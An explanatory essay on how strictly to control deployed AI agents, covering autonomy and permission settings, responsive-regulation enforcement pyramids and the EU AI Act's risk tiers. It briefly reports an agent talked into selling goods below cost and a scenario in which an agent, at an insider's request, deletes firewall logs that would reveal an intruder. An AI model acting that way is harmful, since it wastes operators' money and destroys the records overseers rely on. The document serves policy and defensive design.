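# How Strictly to Control Deployed AI Agents: Responsive Regulation, Risk Tiers and Technical Limits

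## AI agents and the controls that can be placed around them

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human supervision. A system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, issues the refund and closes the ticket is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. Businesses already use agents to write software and handle routine transactions. Because agents act, their mistakes can do damage before anyone reviews their output. The available controls range from written advice for companies to limits that an agent cannot exceed, whatever it attempts. Regulators, lawyers and engineers disagree about how strict the controls should be, what should tighten or loosen them, and who should decide.

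There is no consensus on the definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most definitions include some independent planning and action over multiple steps. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, adds in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent does more than look things up, because it uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting.

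*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an office vending machine. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of the machine, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The losses were small, and they came from a series of separate actions rather than one bad answer. Some of those actions were easy to block. For example, a price floor in the payment software would have prevented Claude from selling the cubes at a loss, however persuasive the customer.

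### How text becomes action

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a list of tools (search the orders, read a file, send an email) and specifies the form of each tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. A separate program reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another request. An agent repairing a faulty program might go through many cycles, requesting a file, then an edit, then a test run, and trying again when the test returns an error.

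Most of the controls in dispute apply between an agent's request and its execution. They are external controls, meaning constraints around the agent rather than dispositions trained into the model. The program that receives a request can run it, refuse it, record it, or hold it until a person agrees. Whoever runs that program decides which requests go through. For most tools, this is the business that built the application. For web search and a few others, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, sometimes for several rounds, and the developer usually sees the results only afterwards.

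Each tool also has permissions that determine what the agent's account can see or change. A database tool with read-only access can find a customer's record but cannot erase it, whatever request the model writes. At the other extreme, some agents' main tool is a whole computer, with a browser, mouse and keyboard. IMDA notes that these agents can do anything a person could do at the same machine.

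### Action-space and autonomy

People who call an agent "powerful" can mean that it has a large action-space or that it has a lot of autonomy. Its action-space is the set of actions it can take, which is fixed by its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without human direction or approval. An agent has less autonomy when its instructions give a detailed procedure than when they tell it to use its judgement, and less when a person must approve its steps more often. IMDA illustrates the difference between action-space and autonomy with one software engineering agent in four configurations.

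| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller action-space** | Sees lists of files, but needs approval to open any of them. Cannot write to files or use the web. | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault. Cannot change files or reach external systems. |
| **Larger action-space** | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure. | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys new features and fixes on its own. |

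A rule that covered only "autonomous" agents would miss an agent that edits a program under supervision, even though that agent can break the program once a person has approved the step or written the procedure. The rule would still apply to an agent that reads everything unsupervised, which can get the diagnosis wrong but cannot break the program.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a more capable model need not be given more autonomy. They contrast an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously with nobody watching with an agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability scores, which measure how well an agent performs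 but reveal little about how much human involvement it requires.

Commercial products already have the two dials. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a "sandbox mode" that determines what the agent can technically do and an "approval policy" that determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder, but it needs approval to edit elsewhere or use the network. A user can instead restrict it to reading files and have it never ask for approval. A user can also remove both the sandbox and the approvals with the "yolo" option, which OpenAI does not recommend. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the reason for having both dials is that the agent can do routine work within a firm boundary without asking the user to confirm every harmless command.

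The trade-off between an agent's autonomy and its reach applies generally. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) agree that the two are distinct but argue that neither can sensibly be set without considering the other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its errors, so its reach has to be limited to what the model can handle reliably. They think an unsupervised agent with read-only access can be acceptable even under demanding rules, and so can a powerful one that acts only when a human triggers each step. An agent with both wide reach and high autonomy is the hardest to justify. They also point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, so a manager's approval doesn't make a payment any easier to recall.

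### Who can change what

The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The operator is the organisation that puts an agent to work. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the operator the "deployer". The word "operator" also has other uses. The DRCF uses it for a middle level of autonomy, Feng and colleagues use it for a user who directs all the work, and the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists both providers and deployers as "operators" under the Act.

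A provider can retrain the model and decides which settings the product has and what their defaults are. It usually cannot know what each customer will connect the agent to. The operator knows, or should know, because it chooses the tasks, provides the accounts and passwords, and decides which actions need a person's approval. The user, who may be an employee or a customer, states the goal and answers the approval requests. Users can often adjust settings too, but IMDA advises against letting them give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

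One firm can hold several of these roles. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's own staff use Codex. OpenAI allows them only the two restricted sandbox modes, and its network policy requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar site. As an operator, OpenAI thus denies its employees an option that it ships to everyone else as a provider. More often, the roles belong to different companies, and still others supply the platform and the tools. An operator may then want a control that only a vendor can build. In that situation, IMDA advises finding another product or giving the agent less to do.

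Regulators rarely control the loop in which an agent runs, so they work through the companies that do, by advising them, demanding information from them or penalising them. Several regulators may have jurisdiction over the same agent. According to the DRCF, a single retail assistant in Britain could raise issues of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety, competition and consumer law.

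### Two scales of strictness

Arguments about whether controls on agents are "too strict" often mix up two scales. Legal measures apply to a company and range roughly from advice to warnings, orders, fines and bans. Technical measures apply to an agent and range from instructions to logging, approval steps, restricted permissions and shutdown.

The technical measures differ in how much they depend on the model's cooperation. An instruction is more text for the model to read, and IMDA warns that such safeguards may be bypassed or "forgotten". Logging doesn't prevent actions by itself, but it lets someone find out what happened. An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it, so its effectiveness depends on how carefully that person reviews the action. Withholding a permission makes the action unavailable to the agent. A restriction is a binding technical limit if a system outside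 the agent enforces it and the agent cannot waive it, as with a spending cap or a missing permission. Shutdown stops everything, including useful work. This ranking is only rough, since a block on one folder may constrain an agent far less than an approval step on every action.

A scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) shows why restricting an agent's access is more reliable than instructing it. An organisation gives an agent the job of installing software patches and lets it write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record that would have exposed an intruder. An instruction to leave the logs alone might have prevented this, but removing the agent's write access to them, as the guidance recommends, would have prevented it regardless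 of what the insider asked.

The same document shows that a measure can be very mild on the legal scale and severe on the technical one. The Australian agency wrote it with five others from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA, one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May 2026. It is advice that companies can choose whether to follow, and it carries no penalty of its own. But the agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also recommend mandatory human approval at decision points, constraints that agents cannot override, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

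A legally binding rule can also place only a light limit on an AI system. EU law has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company can comply by adding a line of text. "Light-touch regulation" of agents could therefore mean gentle treatment of companies or loose limits on machines, and someone can favour either without the other.

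### Proportionality and the four views

Proportionality means that a control should be no stricter than the risk warrants. The harm it prevents should justify the delay, lost usefulness and demands on people's attention that it causes. If a milder control would work equally well, it is the better choice. Courts use a more exact version of this test.

IMDA describes how a company, Dayos, set controls on an agent that handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar jobs, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, such as repairing a faulty connection between two systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle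 the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software into live use. IMDA reports that the agent cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year but gives no error rates, so the case illustrates the method but is not evidence that Dayos gave each type of request the right level of control.

Few people object to proportionality in the abstract. The argument is over who should make the judgement, and when. Four views have serious support:

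- Regulators should begin with persuasion and escalate to orders and penalties when a company fails to respond, an approach known as responsive regulation.
- Lawmakers should fix controls in advance according to the risk of the use, as the EU AI Act does.
- Operators should choose the controls for their own agents, with official guidance to help them and existing law to hold them responsible, which is broadly the approach behind Singapore's framework.
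- Nobody should deploy an agent capable of serious harm until binding technical limits are in place.

These approaches can be combined. A legislature could set binding limits for the most dangerous uses and leave the rest to operators. But each approach depends on assumptions that supporters of the others doubt. Persuasion with penalties in reserve works only if companies change their conduct when a regulator escalates, and if regulators can escalate before the harm is done. Fixed tiers work only if someone can know an agent's risk in advance, which is difficult when changing two settings can turn an agent that lists files into one that deploys code. Relying on operators' judgement makes sense only if operators can see what their agents are doing once they are in use, and if the law will hold those who choose badly accountable. The case for binding limits depends on whether they can withstand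 both attackers and staff who want the work finished, without making the agent useless.

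## Persuasion first, penalties in reserve: responsive regulation

The case for starting with persuasion comes largely from research on nursing homes, coal mines and drug factories. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators should become stricter or more lenient depending on how a company behaves. They wanted to move past a stale debate between supporters of strong state regulation of business and supporters of deregulation.

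At the time, most regulators relied on persuasion, while most academics who studied them thought that companies obeyed only under threat. The academics suspected the regulators of serving industry's interests, and the regulators thought the academics had no idea how to get results.

The criminologist John Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and following inspectors on their rounds, and he found evidence for both sides. Some businesses cut corners whenever it was profitable. But nursing homes agreed to expensive improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. When he asked managers why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Often the same manager cared about both profit and responsibility, and acted on different motives in different months.

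If that is right, neither persuasion nor punishment works alone. A company that only wants money will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while one that is trying to do the right thing will resent being treated as a crook and may stop trying. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate that Chester Bowles made from his experience of American price controls in the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This is one official's impression, not a measurement, but it explains why a regulator might need to punish some firms, even if only rarely.

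Persuasion also takes fewer resources than prosecution. A mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Ayres and Braithwaite also think that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This argument applies with some force to AI agents, since a rule that listed today's risky tools would miss any new ones an operator connected next month. Fry (2025) reaches a related view in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. She argues that some AI technologies create uncertainties too deep to calculate as risks, and suggests that AI governance should pay more attention to responsiveness and use several regulatory instruments.

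### Up the pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. Their example has six levels, and they say it might suit nursing homes, which Braithwaite was then studying in Australia and the United States. Suppose Australian inspectors find a home tying confused residents to their chairs, which lets it employ fewer staff.

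1. **Persuasion.** The inspectors discuss their draft report with the managers, negotiate an "agreed action plan" and return over the next month or two to check on it.
2. **Warning letter.** The residents are still in restraints, so the regulator writes to say what will happen next.
3. **Civil penalty.** The regulator fines the home.
4. **Criminal prosecution.** The owners now face a conviction and the publicity that goes with it.
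5. **Suspension.** The home temporarily loses its licence to operate.
6. **Revocation.** The home loses its licence for good, and the residents move elsewhere.

If the home unties its residents at any point, the regulator stops escalating and goes back to treating the managers as people who want to do the job properly. Forgiveness gives them a reason to reform, because a company that expects punishment either way has little to gain by improving.

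The levels work on different motives. Persuasion appeals to an owner's sense of responsibility, and fines and prosecutions appeal to self-interest. Suspension and revocation work even on an owner who responds to neither, because they take away the ability to do harm. Braithwaite never met such an owner, but regulators told him about some who hated taking orders so much that they let the government close them down.

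Responsive regulation starts with persuasion for every company, even those that look ruthless, partly because the regulator may be wrong about them and a false accusation can make a willing company hostile. Inspectors who are friendly and try to persuade also learn more. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety managers take inspectors aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on the fix. A company running agents may well have an engineer who would like someone to insist on tighter permissions.

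The penalties at the top of the pyramid matter even if the regulator almost never uses them. A company that ignores a warning knows that a fine comes next and something worse after that, so it does best to settle early. Without escalation, a company could also save money by dragging out negotiations, since every month of talks postpones the cost of complying. Ayres and Braithwaite compare a good regulator to a sheepdog, which is friendly to animals that cooperate and seldom bites, but moves from a bark to a growl to bared teeth when they don't.

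Regulators need moderate sanctions as well as severe ones. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it for ordinary breaches, and the stations know this. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid". He gives Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007 as an example of a well-built one. Between a warning and a prosecution, the Irish regulator can issue a compliance notice, obtain a written promise to comply, seek an order prohibiting the conduct or demand a fixed payment.

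The book offers thin evidence for the value of severe penalties at the top of the pyramid. It comes from a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. The study shows that drastic powers and a gentle approach can occur together, but Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) narrowed the claim, because violence at the peak of a pyramid can be counterproductive. Whether ordinary companies respond to escalation is a separate empirical question. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in 2008 that regulators must respond to much more than a company's behaviour.

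A regulator starts with persuasion by default but can sometimes skip levels. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion will fail with a company that cares only about profit and will never meet the regulator again, such as a trader who passes through a foreign customs post once. Even then, they think a state has the resources to punish automatically only for the most serious offences. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in *Smart regulation*, add a second exception, for a serious risk of imminent irreversible or catastrophic damage. This exception could cover many AI agents, because a warning letter is of little use after an agent has, for example, erased the only copy of a company's records. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence of how many agents it could cover.

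### The arithmetic of a single breach

The argument so far depends on managers having some sense of responsibility, but the political scientist John Scholz reached the same policy by assuming that they have none. He modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In his pollution example, which Ayres and Braithwaite reprint, if the company cooperates and the regulator is flexible, the company spends $2 million and 100 tons of sulphur are removed from the air. If the company evades the rules and the regulator enforces them to the letter, the company spends $3 million and only 75 tons are removed.

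Scholz's solution is "tit for tat". The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, punishes it in the next round, and cooperates again as soon as the company complies. To see when this works, suppose a company receives the following payoffs in each round, where higher is better:

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company cheats** | 5 | 1 |

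In a single round, the company should cheat. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is cooperating, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is punishing. If there are more rounds, the company also has to consider its later payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator detects a breach. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. *δ* is lower if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

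Say the company cheats once and then goes back to complying. If the regulator has detected the breach, the company takes one round of punishment and gets 0. If not, it gets the usual 3. After that, everything is the same as if it had never cheated, so only two rounds matter:

- Complying in both rounds is worth 3 + 3*δ*.
- Cheating in the first is worth 5 + 3*δ*(1 − *p*).

By cheating, the company gains 2 now and risks losing 3 later. Cheating therefore brings no net gain only if 3*pδ* is at least 2, so *pδ* must be at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the company breaks even.

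That condition is hard to meet. If the discount factor is 0.9, the regulator has to catch about 74% of breaches. If it catches fewer than two-thirds, one round of punishment won't deter even a company that values the future as much as the present. Ayres and Braithwaite report that American inspectors monitored only 1 or 2% of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. Tip-offs can reveal breaches that inspectors don't see, but perhaps not enough to reach two-thirds.

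The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Scholz's example, cheating saves the company $1 million, and complying under a punitive regulator costs it an extra $2 million, so *p* × *δ* needs to be only 1/2. A regulator can lower the threshold by punishing for longer. With the payoffs in the table and a discount factor of 0.9, two rounds of punishment reduce the necessary detection rate from 74% to 39%. The regulator can also punish more harshly. If a punished company gets −7 instead of 0, a detection rate of 22% is enough.

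This is the formal argument for having tougher penalties to escalate to, and it also shows why a single drastic sanction can fail. Suppose closure would cost the company 100, but the regulator would dare to order it in only one of every hundred cases it detects. The company's expected loss is then at most 1, less than the 2 it gains by cheating. A fine of 10 that the regulator always imposes would be a much better deterrent.

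AI agents could change both terms. Software can record every request an agent makes, which might raise *p* far above anything possible in a nursing home if the regulator can see the records and has people who can interpret them. But *δ* may be low for a start-up that expects to be sold or run out of money within a year, or for an operator that can close one company and open another.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

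Regulators with little time and less technical knowledge than the companies they oversee have another option, which Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own rules. After hearing from interested groups, the regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak, and it cannot approve anything below the legislature's minimum. The company pays for its own compliance staff, and government inspectors mainly check that those staff are independent and tough enough. If managers overrule the compliance director, the director must report it to the regulator or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's own rules is also an offence.

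The proposal relies on insiders being able to see more than outsiders. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance notice. A quality manager at another firm suspected that his laboratory was ignoring bad results, so he sometimes slipped under-strength samples into the batch to see whether anyone noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

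However, insiders may be less motivated to find problems. Companies that regulate themselves voluntarily tend to ignore advice that costs money and brings no benefit. When Braithwaite asked a production manager in Guatemala whether he saw the auditors from headquarters as part of his team, the manager called them "a pain in the ass". The scheme therefore requires directors to report managers who overrule them.

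The rules for an AI agent might state which tools it can use, how much it can spend and which actions need a person's approval. OpenAI already restricts how its own staff run Codex, but it can presumably relax that policy whenever it likes. Under enforced self-regulation, a company would need the regulator's agreement to relax such a policy, and breaking the policy would be illegal. The company could also copy the quality manager's trick by feeding its agent a fraudulent refund request and checking whether the employee who approves refunds rejects it.

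This would suit AI agents, because their risk depends heavily on how each company sets them up. But regulators would have to judge thousands of different set-ups, which may be harder than writing one set of rules. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest default rules for companies that don't want to write their own, and direct inspection for those too small to afford compliance staff.

They place enforced self-regulation on the second level of another pyramid, for whole industries. A government would leave an industry alone if it regulated itself well. Otherwise the government would impose enforced self-regulation, then ordinary government rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and finally rules with automatic penalties. Governments have used this pyramid much less than the first. Scott thinks European governments still tend to adopt rules without properly considering the alternatives.

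### Watching the regulator, and rewarding the company

Responsive regulation gives officials a lot of discretion, and they can misuse it. The conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as repeated meetings between the same people, can also make them too friendly, or corrupt. Rotating inspectors reduces that risk but breaks up the relationships that make persuasion work.

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to bring in a public-interest group, such as a trade union or a consumer association, as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, have a seat at the negotiations, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator failed to act. A company that wanted to buy leniency would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, and other groups could expose and replace a group that was bought off.

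The obvious objection is that campaigners may prefer a public fight to a sensible settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite think campaigners do this largely because they have no real power, and that groups able to win practical improvements will pursue those instead. That seems plausible, but Ayres and Braithwaite offer little evidence and call for trials. They also discuss a study that points the other way, in which Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, and bad enforcement may produce more complaints.

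The group could also be hard to choose. The people at risk from a bank's agent might be the bank's customers, its employees or strangers whose accounts the agent can reach. Any group that saw the agent's records would have to keep those people's details confidential.

Braithwaite later added a pyramid of supports to the pyramid of sanctions used to correct companies' failures. *The essence of responsive regulation* (Braithwaite, 2011) treats both as central to the theory. The supports build on a company's strengths, so that the best companies raise the standard and the rest come under pressure to follow. A regulator might start by praising an operator that had designed its agent's permissions well, then help it publish the design, and later give it an award.

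Braithwaite is more doubtful about material rewards. In *Rewards and Regulation* (2002), he argues that companies are more likely to manipulate a regulator's rewards than a market's, because most companies in a competitive market can earn more only by competing, whereas they cannot take their business to a rival regulator. He concludes that punishment is the more useful tool. The psychological research in the 1992 book supports him to some extent. In more than 50 experiments, rewards and other inducements that people found controlling tended to weaken their motivation once the rewards stopped. Telling people that they were the kind of person who helps others worked better, and nursing-home inspectors often used a similar approach.

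### Industry bodies and other companies as enforcers

A regulator can share the work of enforcement with others. The regulation scholars Peter Grabosky and Neil Gunningham helped to develop a three-sided version of the pyramid, in which government escalates on one side, industry bodies on another, and third parties such as customers, insurers and campaigners on the last. It is part of what Gunningham and Sinclair call "smart regulation", which combines several kinds of rule and several kinds of enforcer.

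Their best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry set up to improve safety after a near meltdown at an American power plant. The institute trained, nagged and shamed its members, and most of them responded. After five frustrating years with those that didn't, it turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government body that could shut a plant down. The two had been in close contact, so their pressure rose in steps, from advice to threatening letters to the prospect of criminal penalties. Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that even one of the most successful self-regulation schemes on record needed a government "gorilla in the closet".

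Other schemes manage without one. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for timber and oversees the firms that certify it. Its power comes from customers who prefer certified wood and can boycott companies that sell anything else.

An AI agent also depends on companies that could restrain it. If it runs on a rented cloud server, the host could warn the operator, restrict the server's internet access or suspend the account. A card network that handles the agent's payments could lower its spending limit or refuse its transactions. An app store that distributes it could hold back an update or remove the app. The operator's insurer could raise the premium, insist on an approval step or decline to renew.

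Some of these measures act on the agent more directly than a government fine does. A fine gives the operator's managers a reason to change the agent, but they still have to change it. A lower card limit constrains the agent immediately, even if the managers do nothing, so a third party can sometimes go straight to a binding technical limit.

There are good reasons not to rely on hosts, payment networks and insurers to police operators. The host and the payment network earn money from the operator, so they may be slow to act against a large customer. Each company sees only part of what the agent does. A payment network sees that an agent bought 400 laptops but not what anyone told it to buy, and an insurer may hear of a problem only when a claim arrives. A suspended operator may find another host the same day, but a mistaken suspension could also put an honest operator out of business with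 nobody to appeal to.

Gunningham and Sinclair also warn that some third parties can act only at the bottom and the top of the pyramid, with nothing in between. An app store that could only send reminders or remove the app would have this problem. They want governments to fill such gaps or help someone else fill them.

### A sample pyramid for a company running agents

The following pyramid is hypothetical. It concerns a retailer whose agent reads customers' orders and pays refunds, but keeps refunding fraudsters.

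| Level | Regulator | Industry body or other company |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Persuasion** | Explains the problem and agrees a plan: by next month, the agent will be unable to pay more than £50 without an employee's approval | Trade association shares a set-up that has worked elsewhere |
| **2. Warning** | Sets a final deadline and asks for the agent's records | Insurer makes the £50 limit a condition of cover |
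| **3. Order** | Legally requires the limit | Payment network lowers the maximum payment on the agent's account |
| **4. Fine** | Fines the retailer for every week without the limit | Insurer raises the premium |
| **5. Suspension** | Forbids the agent to pay refunds until an outside test shows that the limit works | Payment network blocks the agent's account |
| **6. Ban** | Forbids the retailer to run any agent that handles customers' money, and prosecutes managers who hid the losses | Cloud host closes the account that the agents run on |

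A retailer that installed the limit at level 3 would go back to level 1, and its next mistake would begin with a conversation.

The technical control stays the same from level 1 to level 4, but the pressure on the retailer to adopt it changes. That pressure has to work on people, because an agent has no reputation or licence to lose.

The regulator would need legal power to take every step from level 3 upwards. If it could only give advice or impose a total ban, the pyramid would be missing its middle levels. The regulator would also need to act against the right company, which might be the supplier of the refund software if the retailer could not set a limit itself.

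Scott describes a more basic complaint from lawyers, that responsive regulation seems to conflict with the principle that the law should apply to everyone equally. When two retailers' agents make the same mistake, one retailer can get a friendly visit and the other a fine because only the first cooperated. Scott's remedy is for regulators to publish their enforcement policies and what they do under them, so that companies know in advance what will lead to harsher or milder treatment. This makes the treatment predictable, but an official must still decide whether a company that missed its deadline was stalling or struggling with difficult software.

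## Setting controls in advance by the risk of the use

Responsive regulation leaves officials to judge whether a company is delaying on purpose or having trouble complying. Lawmakers can remove much of that discretion by deciding in advance what each use of AI requires. Under risk-based regulation, a bank has stricter duties for its loan agent than a shop has for its refund agent if the loan agent's mistakes are more likely or more harmful. Two banks with the same agent have the same duties, regardless of their relationships with their inspectors.

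The first argument for this approach is that inspectors are scarce. Suppose that 1,000 companies run agents and a regulator can inspect 100 of them a year. Fifty of the agents decide who gets a loan, and each has a 10% chance of a fault that would harm 1,000 people. The other 950 book meeting rooms, and each has a 1% chance of a fault that would harm 10 people. On average, an uninspected loan agent harms 100 people and an uninspected booking agent harms 0.1. If inspectors find and fix every fault, 100 random inspections prevent harm to about 510 people, while inspecting all the loan agents first prevents harm to about 5,000. These figures are invented, and the advantage depends on the regulator correctly identifying which agents are dangerous.

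Companies benefit too, because they know their duties before they build anything. Designing an agent to keep proper records from the start costs a provider much less than rebuilding one that hundreds of customers already use. Companies with low-risk products can largely ignore the regulator.

Persuasion also tends to miss harms that nobody reports. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. A rejected job applicant can't see how the other 400 applicants scored, so a regulator that waits for complaints may never hear about the problem.

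Britain adopted risk-based inspection after the Hampton Report of March 2005. The government had asked the businessman Philip Hampton how to reduce the burden of inspections and forms without weakening protection. Hampton recommended that regulators assess risk before choosing whom to inspect, and inspect no one without a reason. He thought this could cut inspections by up to a third. The assessments would cover a company's record as well as the dangers of its trade, and regulators would still carry out a few random inspections.

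Parliament drew on the report and a later review of penalties when it passed the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, which in effect wrote Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid into British law. Inspectors would decide where to go based on risk, and what to do there based partly on the company's conduct. The two approaches are therefore easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest.

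Hampton used risk mainly to allocate inspectors. A low-risk butcher still had to obey food law but was inspected less often. Under the EU AI Act, the legal requirements themselves depend on risk.

### The EU's tiers

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes that EU legislators made to the Act in July 2026. The table lists the maximum fines for large companies, for which the higher of the two figures applies.

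| Tier | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited practices** | Social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | February 2025; one newer ban from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| **High-risk systems** | Exam scoring, AI in surgical robots | Testing, records, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | €15 million or 3% |
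| **Transparency duties** | Chatbots, image generators | Disclosure or labelling | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| **Everything else** | Spam filters | Almost nothing specific to AI | – | – |
| **General-purpose models (separate rules)** | The large language models inside most agents | Documentation, plus safety duties for the most capable | August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

A system can have duties from more than one row. For example, a high-risk system that talks to the public must also meet the transparency duties.

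The Act prohibits nine practices. It bans harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and social scoring. Five more bans concern surveillance and prediction: predicting crime from someone's profile alone, scraping faces from the internet, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The newest ban covers AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent, or of children.

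An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of one, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside body's approval before sale, as lifts and many medical devices do. The 2026 amendments exclude software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also moved machinery to its own sectoral rules to avoid overlapping requirements, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

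A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services, such as credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the tier if it poses no significant risk. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for odd patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider must document why it claims the exemption and register the system. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

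When the Commission adds a use to the list, it must consider how autonomously the AI acts, whether a person can override it and how easily someone can reverse the result. These questions also matter to anyone designing controls on an agent. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, and legislators must amend the Act to add a new area. An operator who gives an agent more autonomy therefore doesn't move it up a tier.

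The transparency duties fall mostly on providers. They must tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose them. Below this tier, providers and operators must help their staff understand AI, and they can sign up to voluntary codes.

General-purpose models have separate rules because one model can be used in thousands of different products. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU market or society, its provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model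 against attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate other models. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

### What high-risk status requires

A software company might sell banks an agent that collects loan applicants' financial records, scores their creditworthiness and approves or rejects their applications. This is a listed use, so the provider must do most of its work before the first sale.

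The provider must start with risk management, identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout the agent's life. It should remove the risks it can through design, add safeguards against the others, and tell the bank what remains. It must also use suitable training data and test the agent against thresholds it chose beforehand. For example, it might decide that the agent may wrongly reject no more than 2% of creditworthy applicants in any age group. The Act sets no such figure. The remaining risk has to be acceptable, but the provider is the first to judge whether it is, so even a law with fixed tiers lets companies decide much of how strict the controls are.

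The agent must automatically keep logs that would help people notice when it has become dangerous or changed substantially. Providers and operators must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

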